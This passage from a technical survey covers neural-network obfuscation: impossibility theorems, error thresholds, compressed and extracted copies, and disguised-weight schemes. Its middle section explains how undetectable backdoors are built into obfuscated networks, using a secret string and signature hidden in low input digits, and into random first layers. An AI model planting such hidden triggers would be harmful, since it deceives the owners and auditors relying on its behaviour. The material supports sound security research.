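An obfuscator that guarantees only 99% agreement on photographs can delete any part of the network that photographs never reach. It can also make the new network reject any input that looks like static, for example by checking whether neighbouring pixels have similar brightness. The robust theorem doesn't allow for either change. The extractors for robust families send practically random strings, so the new network would reject all their queries.

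Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built networks with a part of the first kind. They connected an image classifier to a separate circuit that checks for a digital signature hidden in the lowest bits of certain pixels. If the signature is valid, the circuit changes the classifier's answer. Ordinary photographs practically never contain a valid signature, so an obfuscator could remove the circuit and the network's answers to them would still agree almost perfectly with the original's.

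If the secret of an unobfuscatable network is only in such a part, deleting the part destroys the secret.

### How much of the data must reach the secret

The deletion argument fails if enough natural inputs reach the unobfuscatable part. The following calculation, a single division, doesn't come from the literature.

Let q be the share of natural inputs that reach the part, and let δ be the total error that the obfuscator may make on natural inputs. As with the branches of Yang and colleagues' function, the obfuscator does the most damage by putting all its errors into this one part. The error rate inside it is then

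δ/q,

or 100% if δ is larger than q. The theorems guarantee extraction only while this rate stays below the extractor's tolerance, which is one half for Bitansky and Paneth's functions and one sixth for those of Yang and colleagues.

With δ = 1% and q = 10%, the error rate inside the part is at most 10%. Both extractors can tolerate this, so they recover the secret. With q = 1%, the error rate inside the part can be 100%, so the obfuscator can replace the whole part with zeros and still stay within the allowed error δ.

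| Share of inputs reaching the part (q) | Highest error rate inside it, for δ = 1% | Tolerance of one sixth | Tolerance of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | Extraction guaranteed | Extraction guaranteed |
| 10% | 10% | Extraction guaranteed | Extraction guaranteed |
| 5% | 20% | No guarantee | Extraction guaranteed |
| 2% | 50% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 1% | 100% | No guarantee | No guarantee |

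For an error of 1%, q has to be above 2% with a tolerance of one half and above 6% with a tolerance of one sixth. The secret may still be at risk where the table gives no guarantee, because an obfuscator that spreads its errors evenly would leave an error rate of only 1% inside the part, whatever q is.

These figures assume that the part can return a long answer. If the classifier outputs only yes or no, the part could encode its long answer with an error-correcting code, take a position in the encoded answer as an additional input, and return the bit at that position. Suitable codes can correct errors in almost a quarter of the bits, so if a fraction e of the single bits is wrong, at most a fraction of about 4e of the long answers have too many errors to correct. The tolerance therefore falls from one half for long answers to about one eighth for single bits, and q has to be above 8% instead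 of 2%.

The inputs that reach the part must also be random enough, because the extractor needs correct answers on random queries. A guarantee of correctness on photographs covers these queries only if they look like something a photograph could contain.

The lowest bits of the pixels are a natural place to put the extractor's queries. In a photograph straight from a camera, electronic noise makes these bits close to random, and a colour photograph with 12 million pixels has 36 million of them. If the unobfuscatable part reads its input from these bits, the extractor can write its query into those of a real photograph and submit the result. An obfuscated network that rejects this image would have to reject many genuine photographs too.

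Small deviations from randomness can matter. Suppose the part reads 128 independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 51%. The probability of an event can then differ by up to about 9 percentage points from its probability under uniform bits. An error rate of 10% on natural inputs could therefore be as high as 19% on the extractor's random queries, which exceeds a tolerance of one sixth but not one half. The designer can reduce the difference by XORing the lowest bits in pairs, because the XOR of two such bits is 1 with probability 49.98%.

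Not all images have random low bits, though. If the background is pure black, for example, its lowest bits are all 0. The obfuscator could then reject any image with noise in the background.

### What counts as preserving a network

One reply to this proposed way around the impossibility is that an obfuscator fails to preserve a network if it deletes part of it. If a disease appears in one scan out of 200, a program that always answers "healthy" agrees with a perfect detector on 99.5% of scans, but it is as useless as a signature verifier that always rejects. In the networks of Ngo and colleagues, the circuit that checks signatures can serve as a watermark or restrict the network to authorised users. Removing that circuit defeats the owner's purpose, even if the network still gives every photograph the same label.

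A customer could ask for 99% agreement on each kind of input separately, including scans that show the disease. If one of these kinds consists of the inputs that reach the unobfuscatable part, the error rate inside that part can't exceed 1%. Extraction then works again if the inputs are random enough, so stricter guarantees for rare inputs make the impossibility harder to avoid.

Agreement is harder to define for networks that generate text or images. Gluch and Goldwasser count any valid answer as correct, and they point out that two generative models would probably answer the same prompt differently. If an obfuscated language model only has to give valid answers, the obfuscator can discard the original and publish some other good model. This reveals nothing about the original, but it doesn't let the owner distribute that particular model.

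How much a weaker promise can achieve also depends on whether others can learn the network's natural behaviour by querying it. If they can, a copy learned this way is a safe approximate obfuscation, but it doesn't protect the natural behaviour, because a competitor could have made the same copy.

Obfuscation would be more valuable for a network whose behaviour nobody can learn from queries. The impossibility theorem does not rule out a method for obfuscating a particular network of this kind, but it does not provide one either.

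Some evidence suggests that the networks containing the most information to hide are also hard to protect. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) proves that if iO exists for all circuits, VBB obfuscation fails for every function family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. Roughly, the outputs of such a family seem to contain more randomness than any polynomial-size program could store. All pseudorandom functions have this property, not just specially built ones. The attacker needs some information besides the obfuscated program, but this information can be the same for every function in the family.

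It is unclear whether trained networks have this property. A network that does well on new photographs must have learned regularities from its training photographs, which makes its behaviour less like that of a random function. An obfuscator that is only guaranteed to preserve the network's outputs on photographs could also delete pseudorandom behaviour that occurs only on other inputs.

### Obfuscating a network by way of a circuit

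The impossibility theorems leave room for iO, and Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, show how to apply it to networks. Their method works for networks whose inputs and output are numbers between 0 and 1:

1. Convert the network into a circuit that reads the first k binary digits of each input.
2. Obfuscate the circuit with iO.
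3. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a network.

The second step preserves the circuit's function exactly, so only the two conversions introduce error. The size of that error depends on how quickly the network's output can change. A network is *L-Lipschitz* if changing every input by at most d changes the output by at most L × d. Cutting off an input after k binary digits changes it by less than 1/2ᵏ, so the circuit's output is within L/2ᵏ of the network's.

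Converting the circuit back to a neural network is less direct, because a circuit's output can jump when an input moves from one k-digit value to the next, while a ReLU network's output changes continuously. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore require that the circuit's outputs differ by at most some ε whenever the inputs are within 1/2ᵏ of each other. The conversion then adds an error of at most 2ε. Their bounds give ε = 3L/2ᵏ for a circuit that came from an L-Lipschitz network, so the total error of all three steps is at most 7L/2ᵏ.

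With L = 100 and k = 20, the error is about 0.0007. If the network classifies an input by whether its output is above 0.5, obfuscation can change the answer only when the original output is within 0.0007 of 0.5. Each additional binary digit halves the error.

The obfuscated network may thus have a small error on every input, but never a large one. The designer can make this error as small as they like, and the method's security doesn't depend on it.

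A language model's inputs need no rounding. They are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so a circuit can represent each one exactly.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) only guarantees that the obfuscated versions of two circuits look alike if the circuits are the same size and compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes if the arithmetic is exact. If the two circuits are padded to the same size, iO therefore hides which order the original used. But if two separately trained networks agree only to within a millionth on every input, their circuits will usually differ in the last digits of some outputs, and iO doesn't guarantee that their obfuscated versions look alike.

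### Hidden behaviour in an obfuscated network

Kalavasis and colleagues developed the method to show how it could help an attacker. In their example, a bank hires a consultancy to build a network that decides on loan applications. The consultancy adds a backdoor before obfuscating the circuit. It can then get any application approved by slightly changing numbers such as the applicant's salary.

The backdoor opens if the lowest digits of the input contain a secret string s and a valid signature of the remaining digits. In place of s, the circuit stores a longer string computed from s with a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. To check for s, the circuit applies the generator to the candidate string in the input's lowest digits and compares the result with the stored string.

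The bank can't detect this backdoor. Suppose we replaced the stored string with a truly random one. The bank couldn't notice the change, because the generator's outputs look random. If s has 128 bits and the stored string has 256, at most one in 2¹²⁸ possible stored strings is the generator's output for some s. Almost certainly, then, no input triggers the backdoor in the new circuit, and the circuit computes the same function as an honest one. By the definition of iO, the bank can't distinguish the obfuscated versions of these two circuits either.

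Agreement on natural data is therefore weak evidence about what an obfuscated network will do. If an obfuscator is allowed to remove behaviour that no photograph triggers, it is also allowed to add such behaviour. In this case, the bank couldn't find the added behaviour by testing the network or reading its code.

The method is far from practical. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) call such constructions "concretely inefficient" and note that even the honest networks must contain obfuscated circuits.

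Bogdanov and colleagues hide a backdoor without obfuscation in networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix, turning n numbers into m, where m is much smaller than n. Designers use such layers because they roughly preserve the distances between typical inputs. The method requires inputs made up of whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values, and later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much.

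A dishonest trainer chooses the matrix together with a secret list of numbers z, so that adding z to any input barely changes the network's output. Honest matrices have such lists too, but finding one as good as z appears to require solving a hard lattice problem. The dishonest matrices are statistically close to honest ones, with a difference that shrinks roughly like √(m/n), so even someone with unlimited computing time couldn't reliably tell whether the trainer cheated. In a small experiment with pictures of clothing, the network placed an altered image of an ankle boot much closer to the original than it placed another ankle boot.

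A network can hide a secret even when all its weights are public, but the secret is only z, which the trainer chose along with the matrix. The layer's weights are not protected even against queries, since anyone who can see the layer's outputs can recover the whole matrix by submitting the n inputs that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

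## What do approximate copies and disguised weights of neural networks reveal in practice?

Compressed copies of a language model often choose the same next token as the original more than 90% of the time. Researchers can copy a small network almost perfectly using only queries, but a few thousand queries produce a much poorer copy of a large one. Weights disguised by several published methods reveal more than queries do, and researchers have used them to rebuild models nearly as accurate as the originals.

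### Copies that count as the same network

Developers often shrink a network before releasing it. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, *pruning* removes some of the weights, and *distillation* trains a new network to imitate the original. These methods show how much a network's outputs can differ from the original's while people still treat the two as the same network, although they aren't meant to hide anything.

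In *Shifter Quantization*, Huang (2026) compared quantized versions of Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model, with the 16-bit original. Huang ran each version on the same 580 passages of encyclopedia text and counted how often its top-ranked token matched the original's.

| Main number of bits per weight | Same first choice | Different choices in 147,900 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96.0–98.0% | 2,900–5,900 |
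| 4 | 92.1–95.0% | 7,400–11,600 |
| 2, tuned with sample text | 83.3–84.0% | 23,600–24,700 |
| 2, without tuning | 78.3–81.7% | 27,100–32,200 |

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar figures for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. At 5.7 bits per weight, agreement was above 96% in three examples.

Bitansky and Paneth's extractor needs just over 50% agreement, and Yang and colleagues' needs just over 83.3%. The 4-bit and 8-bit copies are well above both thresholds. But their agreement was measured on ordinary text, not on the practically random inputs that the extractors send, so it doesn't guarantee that extraction would work.

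If users accept a 5% error on natural text, an obfuscator might have room to hide a secret in a part of the program that at most 10% of inputs reach. By the calculation in the previous section, even the more tolerant extractor is guaranteed to work only above that share.

Agreement also depends on whether an output means a single token or a whole answer. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and one different token can change everything after it. If each token matched independently with probability 98%, a 100-token answer would be identical only 13% of the time. At 95% per token, this falls to 0.6%. The real chances are probably higher because disagreements tend to cluster, as *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) observed. Still, a copy that matches the original on 95% of single tokens can match it on few long answers.

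Felicio studied 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models and proved a limit on where a copy can disagree with its original. A copy's top token can differ from the original's only if the copy moves at least half the probability gap between the original's top two tokens. If the original gives them 41% and 39%, moving one percentage point can be enough. If it gives them 90% and 5%, the copy must move at least 42.5 points.

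Small changes to a network's weights mainly affect inputs for which its top answers score almost equally. A malicious obfuscator would choose its errors to defeat an extractor, so compressed networks are weak evidence about the worst case. Compression also leaves the weights readable, however closely the compressed network matches the original.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

Developers report accuracy more often than agreement. If a network and its copy each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, they can give the same answer on anywhere from 60 to 100 of them.

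| Questions the copy gets wrong | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The same 20 as the original, with the same wrong answers | 80% | 100% |
| The same 20 as the original, with different wrong answers | 80% | 80% |
| 20 questions that the original gets right | 80% | 60% |

In the last row, the copy fixes 20 of the original's mistakes and makes 20 new ones. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, express this as a formula. If v answers change between right and wrong, and a fraction f of these changes are improvements, the score on N questions changes by

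v(2f − 1)/N.

Here v is 40 and f is one half, so the score stays the same. If 22 of the 40 changes were improvements, the score would rise by 4 percentage points.

Cancellation of this kind is common. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, each on one task. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in half of those 145, at least 7.2% of the answers had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, the compressed model missed 34 of 198 questions that the original got right and got right 34 that the original missed, so a third of its answers had changed. The true disagreement may be larger, because Singh didn't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

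In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) saw a milder version of this in a model that answers questions about images. Storing its weights in 4 bits changed 265 of 9,000 answers (2.9%) but barely changed its accuracy.

Two copies that agree with the original model about equally often can also differ in accuracy. Felicio pruned the same model with two methods that changed nearly the same share of its token choices. One pruned copy lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy, while the other gained 4.8.

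Distilled networks also differ from their originals. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), networks trained to imitate others of the same design never reached 100% agreement with them. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between how closely a distilled language model matched its teacher and how well it performed. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) reports that, for image classifiers, the accuracy gained from distillation varied between pairs of networks while agreement stayed about the same.

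An obfuscator that promises only to preserve accuracy therefore promises much less than one that preserves outputs.

### How much queries give away

Distillation from outputs alone copies a network by querying it. Some researchers also try to recover the weights, but they can do so only up to changes that leave the outputs the same. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant term while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes, so no query can reveal which version the owner has.

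The usual goal is therefore a *functionally equivalent* copy. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) defines this as a network that gives the same raw output on every input. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) uses a looser definition, in which the relative error must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This allows small numerical errors and occasional large ones.

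For small networks, researchers have come very close to this goal. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov copied a network with 100,000 parameters that recognised handwritten digits, using about three million queries and less than an hour of computation. The copy's outputs were within about one 30-millionth of the original's on all inputs, and its weights matched too, apart from the kind of changes just described.

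Such results need favourable conditions. *Navigating the Deep* assumes that the attacker knows the network's layout, can submit any list of real numbers as input, and sees the complete output, computed with 64-bit precision. It covers only plain ReLU networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) studies attackers who see only the predicted label. It measures how often the copy's labels match the original's separately from the accuracy of the recovered weights, since a copy can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

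Language models are harder to copy in this way, partly because users can submit only tokens and so can't change an input by a tiny amount. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small commercial language models from OpenAI for under $20. This gave them some of the weights but not a working copy.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, measured how well an attacker could copy the behaviour of larger networks. They used four models with 86 million to 1.54 billion parameters, which the owner had adapted from public models to classify text or images. The attacker started from the same public model and trained it on at most 1% as many labelled examples as the owner had, roughly 600 to 3,900 depending on the task. These copies were right 62.5% of the time on average. An attacker with the same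 examples and full access to the private weights reached 91.1%.

The gap may understate how much queries reveal, because the 62.5% result doesn't establish the limit of oracle access. One copy scored 51.2% on a task with two possible answers, barely better than chance, so better training might get more from the same examples. The simulator in the VBB definition can also make any polynomial number of queries, not just a few thousand.

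### Disguised weights and trusted hardware

Zhou and colleagues studied how much an attacker gains from disguised weights. The methods they tested rely on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that even the device's owner can't inspect. This environment is too slow to run a large model by itself, so it sends disguised weights to an ordinary graphics chip, which does most of the multiplication. The trusted environment then corrects the results.

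For example, suppose a layer multiplies the input (1, 1) by a matrix with columns (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct result is (2, 4). The trusted part multiplies the first column by 5 and the second by 2, then swaps the columns. The graphics chip receives the columns (2, 6) and (10, 0) and returns (8, 10). The trusted part swaps these numbers back, divides them by 5 and 2, and gets (2, 4).

This disguise doesn't change the network's output. Other methods add a simple pattern to the weights and subtract its effect afterwards. Zhou and colleagues tested five published schemes (NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak) and a sixth that combined all their operations. The table shows the average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

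| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Disguised weights, used as they are | 39.6–41.1% |
| Public model and a few labelled examples | 62.5% |
| Weights recovered from the disguised ones | 90.0–90.6% |
| The private weights themselves | 91.1% |

No recovered copy was more than three percentage points below the full-access copy on any task. The study reports accuracy rather than agreement, but accuracy sets a minimum for agreement. If two networks are right 90.0% and 91.1% of the time, they must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 81.1% of questions. In a closer check on one model, the attack also recovered the disguise almost perfectly, so it revealed weights as well as behaviour.

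The schemes failed because they preserved too much structure. Scaling and reordering the columns of a matrix does not change any column's direction, and a private model adapted from a public model still resembles the public one.

The paper proves that every efficient combination of the schemes' four basic operations can be written in one common form, so an attack on that form is relevant to all of these combinations, including unpublished ones. The theorem doesn't prove that the attack always succeeds, and it doesn't cover schemes that use other operations. Breaking these schemes is therefore very different from proving an impossibility theorem, which would cover every possible method.

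Zhou and colleagues also propose a new scheme that mixes the columns and rows with each other. Under the same attack, the average accuracy of the stolen models fell to 62.2%, about the same as that of models stolen using queries alone. But they didn't adapt the attack to the new scheme, and they don't claim that the scheme is universally secure.

The average also hides some leakage. On one task, the attack reached 66.9% with the disguised weights, compared with 51.2% without them. On others it did worse than queries alone, but a real attacker could ignore the disguised weights in those cases. Choosing the better method in each of the nine published cases gives an average of 65.6%, compared with 62.4% for queries alone. A difference this small could be chance, but VBB security would have to hold against every efficient attack, not just this one.

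The impossibility theorems don't apply directly to schemes with trusted hardware, because some steps run inside a sealed chip, so the user never has a complete program to give to an extractor. Security then depends on the chip as well as the disguise. Zhou and colleagues assume the chip is secure and don't study attacks on it.

### A disguise that changes the outputs

Some methods allow small errors in exchange for better hiding. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called AloePri, which protects a customer's prompts and the model's answers from the company whose servers run the model. It needs no trusted hardware.

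The customer secretly reassigns the tokens, so that the number for one word might stand for another, and adapts the model's weights to match. The server then receives a scrambled prompt and returns a scrambled answer, which the customer decodes. The customer also adds random noise to the weights to make the secret assignment harder to find. This noise causes errors, and the method's definition sets an upper bound on their average size.

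AloePri reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a 671-billion-parameter model, by 0.0% to 3.5%. The attacks that Lin and colleagues tried recovered less than 5% of the tokens. Several earlier methods reduced accuracy by more than 30%, and attacks on them still recovered over half of the tokens.

A loss of 3.5 percentage points means that at least 3.5% of answers changed, but many more could have changed in ways that cancelled out. Unlike the errors in obfuscators for compute-and-compare programs, AloePri's errors come from something that helps to keep a secret, in this case the customer's text. But AloePri doesn't hide the model from the people who use it, so its success doesn't bear on whether approximation makes VBB obfuscation of networks possible.

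### Giving the user the whole program

The setting closest to VBB obfuscation is one where users receive a complete program and run it on ordinary hardware. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation*, built a tool for this called FLOB. It replaces simple arithmetic with equivalent but confusing formulas. For instance, it can replace x − y with

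(x ⊕ y) − 2 · (¬x ∧ y),

where ⊕, ¬ and ∧ act on the binary digits of the numbers. With x = 6 and y = 3, or 110 and 011 in binary, this gives 5 − 2 × 1 = 3, as it should.

FLOB adds no numerical error. On seven networks, a standard reverse-engineering tool identified an average of 4.51% of the operations (such as convolutions) in programs protected by FLOB, compared with about 37% for the best earlier obfuscation method. Hu and colleagues say the purpose of obfuscation is to make reverse engineering harder, and don't claim to prevent it.

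FLOB preserves the network's function exactly, so the original impossibility theorem applies to it without the complications of approximate correctness. If someone used FLOB on a network that contained Barak and colleagues' unobfuscatable function, their extractor would recover the secret without simplifying any formulas. For an ordinary network, the theorem doesn't establish whether FLOB's output hides the weights. The figure of 4.51% measures what one existing tool could identify, and a better tool might identify much more.
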